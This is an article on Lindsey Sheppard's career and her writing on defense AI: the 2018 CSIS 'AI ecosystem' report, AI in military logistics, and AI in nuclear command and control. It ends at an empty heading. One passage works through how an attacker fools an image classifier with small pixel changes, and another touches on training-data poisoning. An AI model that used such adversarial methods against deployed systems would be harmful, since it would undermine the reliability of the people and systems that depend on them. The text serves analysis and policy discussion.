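# Lindsey R. Sheppard: career and published work on defense AI

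## Engineering training, laboratory work and the move to CSIS

Lindsey R. Sheppard is an aerospace engineer who moved from US defense laboratories to policy research and then to the Department of Defense, where she became director of the Advanced Command and Control Accelerator (AC2A). AC2A is part of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the department's central AI office, which was renamed the Super Intelligence Office in autumn 2026. According to her official biography, CDAO's *Lindsey Sheppard*, AC2A governs the effort to connect command and control across the services and their allies. In 2018, Hunter, Sheppard and colleagues argued in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* that enthusiasm for AI had obscured its dependence on skilled people, data and technical reliability. Sheppard was then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS),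 a Washington research institute on foreign and defense policy.

Sheppard holds a bachelor's and a master's degree in aerospace engineering from the Georgia Institute of Technology, according to *Lindsey Sheppard*, a speaker biography on the website of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. She took part in an ITIF event on national AI strategy in December 2018. The biography lists two employers before CSIS, the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory and the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI). At each she was a member of the technical staff, a common title for engineers and scientists at such institutions.

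### Draper and GTRI

Draper is an independent nonprofit laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It began as the Instrumentation Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and separated from the university in 1973. Its founder, Charles Stark Draper, pioneered inertial guidance, in which gyroscopes and accelerometers measure a vehicle's turns and changes in speed, and a computer uses them to calculate its position. Inertial guidance needs no outside signal, so an enemy cannot jam it. The laboratory designed the guidance computer for the Apollo moon landings and has long supplied guidance for the Navy's submarine-launched nuclear missiles.

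GTRI is the applied research arm of Georgia Tech, and much of its work involves imitating enemy systems. One of its laboratories builds replicas of threat radars and simulations of missiles, as well as drones, power systems and food-processing technology, according to GTRI (2024). The institute also developed a defensive suite for the C-130H transport aircraft that combines threat information from on and off the aircraft in a single display for the crew. The suite passed its last flight test in January 2023, Georgia Tech reported. Sheppard had left laboratory work by then.

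Sheppard's biographies list her specialties and a role, but none of these projects and no thesis or technical paper.

### The technical fields

ITIF credited Sheppard with expertise in modeling and simulation, system architecture, electronic warfare and radar, drawn from five years in defense research and development.

A radar sends out a radio pulse and times the echo. Radio waves travel about 300 meters in a millionth of a second, so an echo that returns after that time comes from an object 150 meters away. A shift in the echo's frequency gives the object's speed toward or away from the radar. In electronic warfare, each side tries to disrupt the other's signals and protect its own. Georgia Tech's *Electronic Warfare Development Targets Fully Adaptive Threat Response Technology* classes an aircraft's jamming of an air defense radar as electronic attack. Electronic protection means keeping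 one's own radar usable when the enemy tries to jam it. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI) notes that communication, navigation and command systems also need the radio spectrum, so electronic warfare extends well beyond radar.

System architecture involves choosing a system's parts and how they connect. For an air defense network, the architect decides which radar sends data to which launcher, over what link, and what the launcher's crew can still do when the link fails. Of the four fields, system architecture is the closest to Sheppard's later work on command and control.

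Modeling and simulation connects the others. A model is a set of equations or rules that stands in for a real thing, and a simulation runs the model forward in time to see what happens. One reason the military pays for this is that, as MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Multisystem Simulation with T2OURNAMINT* (2017) explains, radars and jammers typically first meet a realistic mix of opponents in field tests, long after engineers have settled the design. The laboratory built a simulated battle theater in which operational radars face jammers and missile seekers. Some simulations also include real equipment. Georgia Tech's *GTRI Huntsville Works to Shorten Modeling and Simulation Testing* (2014) describes how GTRI engineers and the Missile Defense Agency test high-altitude air defense missiles without firing one. In these "hardware-in-the-loop" tests, a physical component reacts to computed signals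 as though it were in flight. Simulation can also be used before any hardware exists. CSIAC (2021), a Defense Department information center, carried an article on the Air Force Research Laboratory's wish to make simulation "ubiquitous" in developing weapon concepts.

Sheppard was the systems engineering lead on such work. A systems engineering lead is responsible for making sure the parts of a project together meet the customer's needs. The lead turns a loose request ("tell us which jammer to buy") into testable requirements, divides the work among specialists, and defines the interfaces, meaning exactly what data each part passes to the next and in what form. Once the parts are combined, the lead checks whether the system meets its specification (verification) and whether it is useful for its purpose (validation). A simulation can pass verification but fail validation if its equations run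 correctly but describe the wrong enemy.

### How a simulation compares two options

ITIF described Sheppard's projects as simulations to evaluate "technology and deployment solutions", that is, what to buy and how to use it. The following example illustrates the distinction with invented numbers and does not describe any of Sheppard's projects.

Suppose an aircraft must fly past a hostile radar that directs missiles. The planner can double the power of the aircraft's jammer, a technology option, or move the route five kilometers farther from the radar, a deployment option.

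The radar's pulse has to travel out and back, so the strength of the echo falls with the fourth power of the distance $R$. The jammer's noise makes the trip only once and falls with the square. Dividing the noise $J$ by the echo $S$ gives

$$\frac{J}{S} \propto \frac{P_J R^2}{\sigma}$$

where $P_J$ is the jammer's power and $\sigma$ is the radar cross section, a measure of how large the aircraft looks to the radar. The ratio shrinks as the aircraft comes closer, until the echo shows through the noise. Engineers call the distance at which this happens the burn-through range. Doubling $P_J$ divides that range by the square root of two, so a burn-through range of 20 kilometers becomes about 14.

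The radar can detect the aircraft inside that burn-through range, $R_b$. If the aircraft flies straight at speed $v$ and passes the radar at a closest distance $d$, it stays detectable for $2\sqrt{R_b^2 - d^2}/v$. The times for the four combinations at 250 meters per second are as follows.

| | Route passes at 10 km | Route passes at 15 km |
|---|---|---|
| Present jammer | 139 seconds in view | 106 seconds in view |
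| Jammer with twice the power | 80 seconds in view | never in view |

On these figures, the longer route cuts the aircraft's exposure by almost a quarter, but this protects the aircraft only if it also carries the stronger jammer. If the missile crew needs between 60 and 100 seconds of clear tracking to complete an attack, with every value in that range equally likely, the simulation can draw a value at random, play out the flight, and repeat this thousands of times. With the present jammer, the crew succeeds in every run on either route, because even the longer route gives it 106 seconds. The stronger jammer alone saves the aircraft in about half the runs, and the two changes together save it in all of them. A planner who compared the options one at a time would have rejected the route change, even though it saves the aircraft in the remaining half of the runs once the new jammer is on board.

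The result depends on the assumptions. If a well-drilled crew needs only 30 to 60 seconds, the stronger jammer fails every time on the near route. The aircraft's radar cross section is not constant either, since it is usually much larger from the side than from the nose. A second radar or a hill would also change the answer. Adding such details turns a page of arithmetic into a software project lasting years, and checking them against measurements is the validation half of the systems engineer's job.

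### Two accounts of the same years

The biographies agree on Sheppard's employers and degrees but describe her work differently. The 2018 biography calls her systems engineering lead on "multiyear efforts building simulation capabilities". The CDAO biography calls her "the programmatic and technical systems engineering lead on various software development projects" and omits the four specialties and the figure of five years. That wording predates her promotion to director, since the same sentence appears in Potomac Officers Club's *Lindsey Sheppard*, which dates from her time as deputy director.

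The two versions are compatible, since a military simulation is a large piece of software and a lead on one could truthfully use either description. The different emphasis fits Sheppard's change of job. A think tank introducing an analyst of military technology had reason to mention radar and electronic warfare, while experience running software projects is more relevant to AC2A, which supplies applications and data services. "Programmatic" also implies that Sheppard managed projects as well as doing the engineering, because in defense usage it refers to schedule, budget and dealings with the sponsor.

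Neither version of the biography gives dates for Sheppard's posts at Draper and GTRI, or makes clear which laboratory ran which project. She was at CSIS by the autumn of 2018. If she had worked in laboratories for the five years just before that without a break, she would have started in 2013 or somewhat earlier, but a gap between jobs, or research done alongside a degree, would change that estimate. Employers and event hosts also tend to print what the subject gives them, so the biographies are good evidence of where Sheppard worked and how she has presented that work, but weaker evidence of how large the projects were or what became of them.

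### CSIS and George Washington University

Sheppard joined the International Security Program at CSIS, a nonprofit that offers policy proposals to both parties. David Abshire and Admiral Arleigh Burke founded CSIS in 1962, and it had 220 full-time staff when Sheppard worked there (CSIS, 2018). The program's director was Kathleen Hicks, a former senior Pentagon official (The Cipher Brief, *Kathleen Hicks*). Hicks later returned to the Pentagon as deputy secretary of defense, and Sheppard served there as a special assistant to the deputy secretary.

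Sheppard started at CSIS as an associate fellow, supporting projects on emerging technology, including AI and machine learning. The earliest firm date for her there is November 5, 2018, when the AI report was scheduled for release, according to CSIS's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence*. Her author page at FedTech, a magazine on government information technology, is titled *Articles By Lindsey R. Sheppard* and mentions only her CSIS post and its subjects, not her laboratory background.

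Sheppard used that background in policy debate on a panel at the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank. In the transcript, *The Future of Warfare* (Hudson Institute, 2019), Alexander Kott, chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, compares the arrival of AI to an invasion by a new intelligent species and predicts that humans will become a minority of the battlefield force. Sheppard spoke next, about logistics, maintenance and resource management. She argued that the military could not do well at the "tactical edge", where the fighting happens, unless it also did well at the "enterprise", the large organization behind it. Asked later about culture, she recalled a Special Operations Command official who had made a sound case for data-driven methods and then added that the command needed to "let the nerds get promoted". She took this as a sign that the organization did not yet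 value the skills it wanted to use, a problem she thought neither cloud computing nor better sensors would fix. One remark is slim evidence about a whole command, but her approach is a systems engineer's, because she treated the people and the supply chain as parts of the system.

She was still an associate fellow in late June 2019, when two industry analysts interviewed her for AI Today Podcast's *State of AI Worldwide* (2019) at a Washington conference. She was promoted to fellow between then and her departure in 2021; CDAO gives the new title but not the date. In these years she kept a systems engineer's concern with checking. In *Accelerating the Defense Department's AI Adoption*, a brief for the Council on Foreign Relations, Sheppard (2020) urged the department to invest in verification, validation and testing for machine learning.

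Sheppard also taught as an adjunct faculty member at George Washington University before entering government. CDAO says her work there and at CSIS focused on emerging technologies and international security, but does not name a course, department or year. The 2018 biography does not mention the teaching, so it may have started later.

Sheppard's last regularly scheduled project at CSIS was the podcast *Tech Unmanned*, which she and her colleague Kaitlyn Johnson launched on June 29, 2021, to get past what they called "technology hand-waving" in defense debates. In the October 5 episode, *EW, David!*, they asked a Defense Department adviser and a CSIS analyst about electronic warfare, Sheppard's old field.

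She left CSIS in 2021, though the exact date is uncertain. The author note in *Influence and Escalation*, by Hersman, Brewer and colleagues, lists her as a former fellow, and CSIS's *Lindsey Sheppard* page dates that report to November 17, 2021. But she again co-hosted *Tech Unmanned* in a November 30 episode on the technical workforce, which CSIS may have recorded before she left.

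## The 2018 report on the AI ecosystem and the articles that followed

In November 2018 CSIS published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security: The Importance of the AI Ecosystem*, by Andrew Hunter, Sheppard, Robert Karlen and Leonardo Balieiro. Hunter and colleagues described what a national security organization needs, besides a good algorithm, to benefit from AI. They called these supports an "AI ecosystem" and divided them into four parts: skilled workers and knowledgeable managers; the ability to capture, handle and use data; a technical foundation of trust, security and reliability; and the investment and policy that allow the other three to grow.

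The team held working roundtables with people from the defense community on how to think about AI applications, what to invest in, why adoption stalls, how to manage AI once it is in service, and what other countries' approaches implied. Roundtable participants can explain why projects fail because they have watched it happen, but their accounts are a poor measure of how often it happens. CSIS's description of most public and private organizations as "woefully underinvested" in these supports was an informed opinion, given without a figure.

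Thales USA, the American arm of a French defense and electronics group, funded the work. Thales calls the report independent. In Thales's launch announcement, its US chief executive, Alan Pellegrini, said the support "helps enhance our engagement in the discussion". Some recommendations suit such a company, notably the advice to work with partner nations that share American objectives and equipment. But the authors also wanted the government to hire small and medium-sized data science firms, which would be Thales's competitors.

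Hunter and colleagues' argument starts from their judgment that AI was still "highly problem-specific and context-dependent". Older, rules-based AI could do only what a programmer had written out in advance. Machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples, had loosened that limit, but success in one field was still very hard to carry over to another, even a closely related one. For instance, a program that finds tanks in desert photographs may miss them in snow. This was the standard view. In a report with the same main title, the Congressional Research Service (2019), which advises Congress, classed all current AI systems as "narrow", meaning that each handled a specific set of problems. If every new problem needs a new system, the work of finding data, training users and testing has to be repeated each time, and an organization that does this work badly gains little from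 any one algorithm.

### Workforce and management

People decide what an algorithm's output means, and they can get it badly wrong even when the algorithm is good. Suppose a classifier searches 100,000 drone images for missile launchers, and 100 of the images contain one. The classifier catches 95 percent of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 2 percent of the images without one. That makes 95 true alarms and 1,998 false ones, so more than 19 alarms in 20 are wrong. A commander who has heard "95 percent accurate" and acts on each alarm will mostly strike places with no launcher. A trained analyst will use the alarms to choose which images to check, and will look at about 2,100 images instead of 100,000 but miss five launchers.

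Ryan Lewis, who spoke on the panel that introduced the report, ran a laboratory that extracted roads and buildings from satellite images. In *Nurturing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an article by the consultant Douglas Samuelson for INFORMS, a professional society of analysts, Lewis says that besides building a model, the team must choose a measure of success that fits the application.

Hunter and colleagues wanted workers who combined technical training with knowledge of the mission. They also warned that users of machine learning would have to learn through "early sub-optimal performance". This demand falls mainly on managers, because if they cancel a project after a poor first trial, they lose the experience that would have improved the second.

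### Data

An algorithm that predicts when a helicopter's gearbox will fail has to compare past vibration readings with past failures. It can't do that if the readings are stored on one network while mechanics record replacements on paper, or if one squadron counts flight hours and another counts engine hours. Hunter and colleagues therefore put database management and the integration of information ahead of AI. They called the neglected work "tech debt", the backlog that builds up when an organization keeps postponing repairs to its systems, and CSIS added that organizations would have to deal with it up front.

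Secrecy makes this harder in defense. Hunter told INFORMS that separate organizations closely guard classified data sets, and that training AI would require "much more openness and sharing". He thought the Chinese government had an advantage because it could combine its data freely.

More data does not always help, however. Erin Hawley of DataRobot, a machine learning company, proposed training a model on past security clearance decisions so that it could sort the backlog of applicants within hours. Such a model learns to predict what earlier investigators decided rather than who was trustworthy, so it would repeat the investigators' mistakes at a much faster rate.

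### Trust, security and reliability

According to the report, how much users need to know about a system's workings depends on the application. An analyst can check a suggested photograph by looking at it, but an officer who receives a recommendation to fire may have only seconds to decide and no independent evidence. Hunter and colleagues argued that trust had to cover the data and the outcomes as well as the algorithm, and that users must understand how an enemy could "spoof" the system with false input.

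Simple arithmetic shows why spoofing works. Take a classifier that multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight, adds up the results, and reports a truck if the total is above zero. Let every weight be either 0.01 or −0.01, and let a certain picture of a truck score 0.5. An attacker who knows the weights changes each pixel by 1 percent of the brightness range, always in the direction that lowers the score. The total change is

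$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1$$

and the score falls to −0.5. The truck has vanished from the output, though a person would see almost no difference in the picture. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by only about 0.01, because its ups and downs nearly cancel. Real image classifiers are more complicated than a weighted sum, but over such small changes many behave much like one. Ordinary testing can miss the weakness entirely, since ordinary noise almost never lines up in the harmful direction.

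David Sparrow of the Institute for Defense Analyses, another member of the launch panel, used artillery to explain a more general difficulty with testing. An army that wants shells to fail less than once in 10 million shots cannot fire 100 million shells to check. If each shell fails with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ shells all work is about $e^{-pn}$, which falls below 5 percent when $n$ reaches about $3/p$. For Sparrow's shells, that is about 30 million shots without a failure. Engineers can instead test the conditions that strain a shell, such as heat or a worn barrel, because they have a theory of what those conditions are. "We don't have a theory like that for AI," Sparrow said. He described the output of deep neural networks as closer to hunches than to solutions, and he wanted a much more aggressive program of experiments.

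Sparrow's objection bears directly on the report's recommendation that the government develop tools for validating and verifying AI. If a theory is missing, money for tools will not be enough, and the department would have to learn from trials which conditions cause failures.

### Investment and policy

A classifier that works when delivered gets worse as the enemy repaints vehicles and builds decoys, so it needs continued funding. Congress gives the Defense Department separate funds for research, for procurement, and for operations and maintenance. That suits aircraft, which are designed, built and then maintained in separate stages. With software, the same programmers may fix a fault one day and add a feature the next, and the two jobs can belong to different accounts. Hunter and colleagues asked the government to change how it budgets for software, and to reform its hiring rules and security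 clearances so that programmers could start work. They also wanted ethical policies and standards to guide how agencies use AI.

They also saw a role for the government in research that brings investors no quick return, especially research on reliability. A shop that recommends the wrong product loses only a sale, so it has little reason to pay for the last fraction of a percent of accuracy. A missile defense crew needs that accuracy, but there are few such customers. They also advised the government to "spread bets" across large and small companies, because nobody could know where the next breakthrough would come from.

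The early response was friendly. Defense & Aerospace Report's *CSIS* (2018), a trade notice, relayed the abstract a week after the launch. Samuelson, who wrote the fullest response, agreed with the report and added historical background. Enthusiasm for AI had surged in the 1960s and again in the 1980s, and both times disappointed sponsors had stopped funding it. Samuelson thought that neglecting people and data could lead to a third disappointment, and cited IBM's Watson, known for winning a television quiz, which reportedly could not contribute until people had done a great deal of work preparing its data.

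### The panel and the articles, 2018 to 2020

On December 4, 2018, a month after the launch, Sheppard took the argument to a panel in the Dirksen Senate Office Building (ITIF, *Why It's Time for the United States to Develop a National AI Strategy*, 2018). The panel marked the release of New's *Why the United States Needs a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018), which called for a healthy "ecosystem" of AI companies along with skills, research and data. Lynne Parker of the White House science office replied that the country did have a strategy, though not in a single document.

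New's *Event Recap* paraphrases two remarks by Sheppard. She thought the defense community had an advantage over other industries in developing AI, and she warned it against forcing AI into projects where it did not help. The recap does not give her reason for the first claim, which is hard to reconcile with the report's account of missing skills and inaccessible data. Her warning follows directly from the belief that AI is problem-specific.

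In February 2019 President Trump issued an executive order on AI, and the Defense Department released its AI strategy the next day. Sheppard welcomed both in *AI is a national security priority*, an opinion article for The Hill, and discussed how agencies should use their budgets. She first called on them to invest in the workforce through training, internships and fellowships, and to let people use their new skills afterwards. She cited the Air Force, which was starting to treat programming languages like foreign languages, with extra pay for those who know them. She also asked agencies to manage data better and to buy software differently from hardware, since software advances in weeks and months while hardware takes years.

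Her example of success was Project Maven, which the Defense Department had begun in 2017 to find objects in drone video. She argued that Maven worked because the department already owned a large store of footage and image recognition had become good enough to use on it. Because this part of the ecosystem already existed, Maven could start quickly, but its success was a weak guide to fields where nobody had kept the data. The article does not mention that Google, a Maven contractor, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after thousands of employees protested. Training and fellowships would not solve that kind of workforce problem.

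The article is less convincing on spoofing. Sheppard wrote that slight distortions could fool image classifiers and took this as proof of "the importance of data quality". Clean, trusted data protects against an enemy who plants false examples in the training set, but it does much less against one who alters images after training, because the weakness lies in the classifier's weights even when its training data is perfect. The problem belongs under reliability and testing, where the 2018 report had put it.

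*Agencies Must Learn How to Unleash the Potential of AI* followed in FedTech, dated July 5, 2019 in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* listing. Writing for government technology managers, Sheppard said the Cold War model of developing technology over many years was "not working anymore". She accepted that countries are in a race over AI, but argued that the winner will be the country that makes AI serve its own goals and values, not the one with the best algorithm. She recommended starting with personnel management, logistics, maintenance and cyberdefense, and training existing staff at every level, since education had never been easier to get.

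In a February 2020 essay on AI in warfare, Sheppard (2020) narrowed the idea of a race, calling the competition for talent the one part of AI that was "actually an arms race". She was also more cautious about analyzing drone video. She had earlier called Maven a success at this task, but now wrote that relying completely on machines for it was still an "unacceptable risk". The two judgments are compatible if Maven's job was to help analysts, but the 2019 article alone could have left readers more optimistic.

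Sheppard also argued in the essay that trained networks are hard to repair. An engineer can usually fix ordinary software by finding and changing the faulty line, but a trained network has no such line because its behavior comes from a very large number of weights acting together. She noted that it is hard even to define the unwanted behavior, and harder to ensure that the system never repeats it. She concluded that anyone who deploys machine learning in war must first assess the consequences of its failures, and that people could not use it to "abdicate responsibility" for decisions.

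Her brief for the Council on Foreign Relations the same year turned these views into a program for the Defense Department. Its introduction, which Segal reproduces in *New Cyber Brief*, repeats the 2018 advice on hiring, clearances and buying software. Sheppard added one recommendation, that the department be ready to show both its own staff and outsiders a return on its spending on AI infrastructure. This was sensible, because databases and test ranges cost money years before they produce results a budget committee can see.

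### The argument in 2026

The technical premise of all this work no longer holds. Sheppard wrote in 2020 that AI was "always purpose-built" and that its capabilities would probably remain quite limited for the foreseeable future. That May, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many different tasks from written instructions, and its successors now write software, interpret images and analyze documents without a separate system for each. The military also uses general-purpose models. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* cites *Wall Street Journal* reports that the Defense Department used one, Anthropic's Claude, to help with the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. In *Behind the Front Line*, a September 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Josh Wallin and Carlton Haelig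 consider near-term uses across the department for AI agents, which carry out multistep tasks on their own.

Only part of the report's account of data still holds. In 2020 Sheppard listed the slow work of labeling examples as one of the main obstacles. General-purpose models are already trained, mostly on material that nobody labeled for the purpose, so a logistics office can try one without first building a training set. But the office cannot use the model to identify which gearbox is due for replacement if the maintenance records are on a network the model cannot access. The office now needs access to data more than it needs labeling, and Hunter had already complained about access to classified data in 2018.

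The advice to spread bets has held up better than the reason the authors gave for it. They expected breakthroughs to be scattered because each AI system was built for a specific problem. Instead, a few companies built models that handle many problems. But OpenAI was a small research laboratory in 2018 and Anthropic did not exist, so a department that had dealt only with large, established companies would have missed both.

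Recent writers describe much the same obstacles to hiring and procurement. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* blames pay caps and slow hiring for the shortage of talent, and urges Congress to let agencies buy AI with "colorless" money, meaning funds not divided into the usual accounts. The institute praises the Trump administration's "bold steps", which makes its finding that the government is still unprepared somewhat more credible. TechRadar's *As the Federal Government races to adopt AI, talent, transparency, and flexibility remain vital* adds that federal budgeting begins a year and a half before the fiscal year does, so agencies must request money for models that nobody has built yet.

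These problems persisted even though officials had heard the diagnosis early. The Department of Defense's October 2019 paper *Campaign for an AI Ready Force* also called for a "whole ecosystem" and named people, data, infrastructure and organizational design as its pillars. It is unclear whether the idea came from CSIS, since New had also used the word "ecosystem" in 2018. Following the advice was harder, because it required changing rules that Congress and other agencies control.

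The 2018 report's argument about evaluation has become stronger. In a CSIS report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), Carol Kuntz warned that AI remained vulnerable to errors "even in domains where it has long been used". She urged the department to develop analytical tools with applications such as sensor and firing networks in mind.

Models have improved greatly since then, but better models are harder to test in one respect. Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, by the rule that applies to Sparrow's shells, and showing a rate below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. A narrow classifier has one task to test, while a general-purpose model may have hundreds of uses in the department. A good record at summarizing reports is weak evidence of how the model will perform when an enemy is feeding it false ones. Each new version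 may also fail in different places, so testers have to repeat much of the work.

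## Writing on nuclear weapons and influence operations, 2020 to 2021

In February 2020 Sheppard called it an unacceptable risk to rely completely on machines to analyze drone video. She then wrote about nuclear weapons in *Left of Launch*, an essay that CSIS published on December 17, 2020. Public discussion of AI and nuclear weapons usually concerns launch authority, meaning whether a machine should take part in the decision to use a weapon and so reduce human control over it. Sheppard wrote of that prospect, "This is a future we should avoid." She was more interested in earlier activities, such as designing a missile or stocking spare parts, which lie far to the left of any decision to launch on a timeline that runs from left to right.

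Sheppard thought these activities needed assessment because AI could enter the nuclear enterprise without senior decision-makers realizing it. The nuclear enterprise consists of the weapons, people, facilities and communications that sustain a country's nuclear forces. She also warned that people might underestimate how much the conventional military's rapid adoption of AI would affect nuclear missions, including nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

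The overlap has since become official policy. The Defense Department's 2022 strategy for connecting sensors and commanders across the services lists integrating NC3 as the fourth of its five lines of effort, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). AC2A, where Sheppard later worked, now governs that effort.

Where keeping AI out of the nuclear enterprise was not "reasonable or feasible", Sheppard expected nuclear specialists to need risk management, which means asking how each use could fail, how much harm would follow and what would catch the failure in time. She sorted the uses into four areas, and later writers have supplied much of the detail on their benefits and risks.

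### The four areas

Security and defense can include guarding nuclear bases and the networks that serve them. In 2007 the Air Force left six nuclear missiles unattended for 36 hours and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana without noticing, Paul Scharre of CNAS recalled in CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025). Scharre opposes wider use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) but agreed that a simple automated check could help. Drones are a newer threat. In June 2025 Ukraine launched them from civilian trucks against five Russian air bases and reportedly hit nuclear-capable bombers, according to *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Software can track a drone swarm faster than guards can, but an enemy may learn to fool it, and a false alarm at a nuclear base during a crisis could look like the start of a war.

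Sheppard's example for intelligence and warning was a vision model that detects when an enemy moves its mobile missile launchers. The model could also help with tipping and cueing, in which one sensor's detection directs another sensor to the same spot. Launchers survive by moving and hiding, so a program that searches many more images than analysts can is valuable. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) reported that the United States was already pursuing such methods to find missiles in North Korea and Iran, while China concentrated on ships and aircraft.

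Mobile launchers and submarines assure a country that it could retaliate after a surprise attack. A program that reliably finds launchers could undermine that assurance. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that a country that loses this assurance has more reason to strike first in a crisis.

Sheppard's third area covers modeling and simulation, optimization, and data analytics, and she wrote that machine learning could shape the design of the next ballistic missile. The United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992 and has relied on simulation since. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy 2023* (2023) recounts this history before setting out the department's hopes for AI. A trained model can imitate a slow physics simulation and compare thousands of designs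 in the time the simulation needs for a few.

Choosing the best of so many designs magnifies the model's errors. Suppose 1,000 designs are equally good, and the model's estimate for each is off by a random amount, typically 2 percent. The highest-scoring design will look about 6.5 percent better than it is, because its score usually includes an unusually large error in its favor. Flight tests would expose such a mistake in a missile. Engineers can test a warhead's parts, but they cannot explode the warhead to check it. The danger at least develops slowly, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* rates modeling warhead aging as a use with less operational risk.

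In logistics and maintenance, Sheppard was concerned that machine learning could become embedded in the infrastructure that supports nuclear weapons. Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the country's land-based nuclear missiles and its bombers, had already been working with the AI company Virtualitics since about 2019, AIwire (2022) reported, and planned to use its software to predict repairs and manage stocks, supplies and staff. The Air Force also wants an AI agent to bring together data from 60 disconnected systems that support the aging Minuteman III missile, according to a Royal Australian Air Force summary. Accurate forecasts would let crews stock the right part before the old one fails, but a wrong forecast may leave a missile out of service. If commanders use the same data to judge how many missiles are ready, their plans will also be wrong. An agent with access to all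 60 systems would also give an intruder a single way into them.

### How an error could reach a leader

In launcher detection, a mistake could be passed to higher levels even while people remain in charge throughout. The setting of this example is Sheppard's, but the events and numbers are invented.

A vision model has learned to recognize launchers mostly from summer photographs. After the first snow, it labels covered timber trucks near a missile base as moving launchers. The detection automatically directs a second satellite to the same road, and the model makes the same mistake with the new images. Another program includes the first detection in a written summary, which a second office cites in its own report. The duty officer has two images and a report, and tells the leader that three sources show launchers leaving their base.

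Suppose the staff had put the chance that the enemy was preparing an attack at 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that a report of this kind is ten times as likely when an attack is coming as when it is not. One report raises the odds to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 percent. Three independent reports would raise them to

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 10 \times 10 \times 10 \approx 10.1$$

which is a probability of about 91 percent. But the reports are not independent, because all three rest on one model's misreading. The staff should have stopped not far above 9 percent, allowing a little for the second photograph's different angle. At 9 percent a leader might ask for more pictures. At 91 percent the same leader might send bombers into the air, and the other side would see them go.

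The staff could catch the error by looking at the original photograph, checking the road with radar, or recording which model produced each report, but a rule that only a human may order a launch requires none of these steps.

### Whether a human in the loop is enough

Governments have concentrated on that rule. CNAS (2024) noted that the Defense Department, in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promised always to keep a human "in the loop" for the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi of China agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Christopher Ford (2026) observes that most people think of this issue first. Sheppard also started with it in 2020.

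The agreement is nonbinding and does not cover the systems that inform the decision. In a 2022 United Nations working paper, the United States, Britain and France went further by promising human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions, though the paper did not mention AI. A draft of the State Department's declaration on military AI contained similar language, but the published version did not, according to Shanahan.

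The best argument for wider use of AI is that it could give a leader more time to think. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, made this argument at the CSIS debate in January 2025, where she supported AI across almost all of NC3 except the automated release of weapons. An intercontinental missile leaves about 25 to 30 minutes for a response. If software cut the time staff needed to identify an attack and calculate where it was heading from 15 minutes to five, a leader with 30 minutes would have 25 left instead of 15. The optimists' case in *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) also includes fewer false alarms and fewer missed attacks, which could result from better warning. Keeping AI out also has risks, since the human record includes dozens of nuclear mishaps and near misses.

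Scharre, who spoke against Mineiro, doubted that leaders would gain the time if they then had to wonder whether to believe the algorithm. He also described how a human in the loop can fail. In 2003, Patriot air defense crews shot down two friendly aircraft while nominally in control of highly automated equipment that they did not understand. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did better in 1983, when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov reasoned that a real surprise attack would involve far more than five, knew that the system was new, and reported a malfunction. His grounds for doubt did not come from the machine, whereas the leader in the timber truck example has no such grounds because the apparent confirmation comes from the same model as the original mistake.

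The two speakers agreed more than the motion suggested. Scharre accepted computer vision for finding mobile launchers, Sheppard's own example, but rejected AI that would predict a surprise attack. His test was whether a task has plenty of data and a clear right answer. Calculating a missile's path should pass, since countries often test missiles and engineers can compare the calculated path with the real one. Predicting a surprise attack fails because there are almost no past cases to learn from. General-purpose models have become much better at unfamiliar problems since the debate, which weakens Scharre's further claim that AI cannot adapt to novelty, but engineers still have no nuclear war to test them on.

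Mineiro held that the person who makes the decision is always responsible for it. The moderator, Heather Williams, then asked whether investigators could always trace who was responsible if AI had contributed to the information and something went wrong. "No. You would not," Mineiro conceded. This is a problem because an organization that cannot trace a mistake will struggle to prevent another.

Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, comes closest to Sheppard's argument. He warns that errors could spread between connected systems and that leaders may not know AI has shaped their view of events. He writes that even Maven's vision models could affect a nuclear decision through other intelligence. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and he wants studies of AI in both NC3 and the conventional systems next to it. His proposals are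 practical steps for the risk management that Sheppard had called for in general terms.

Shanahan and Mineiro disagree about how widely AI is already used in NC3. Mineiro said it was in use throughout, from chip design to the analysis of missile warning data. Eight months later, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. They probably differ partly because Mineiro used a broad definition from US law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations toward human-set goals. A pledge to limit AI in NC3 will be hard to check if experts cannot agree on what counts as AI there.

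Advisers to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, raised the concern that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient", because new technologies can corrupt the information that person relies on. Shaw and colleagues interviewed 32 experts for the resulting study, which lists better warning as an opportunity alongside the risks. CNAS's *The AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) recommends criteria for how and when to keep humans in the loop across all nuclear-related processes, which would extend the human-in-the-loop rule to steps well before launch.

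### *Influence and Escalation*

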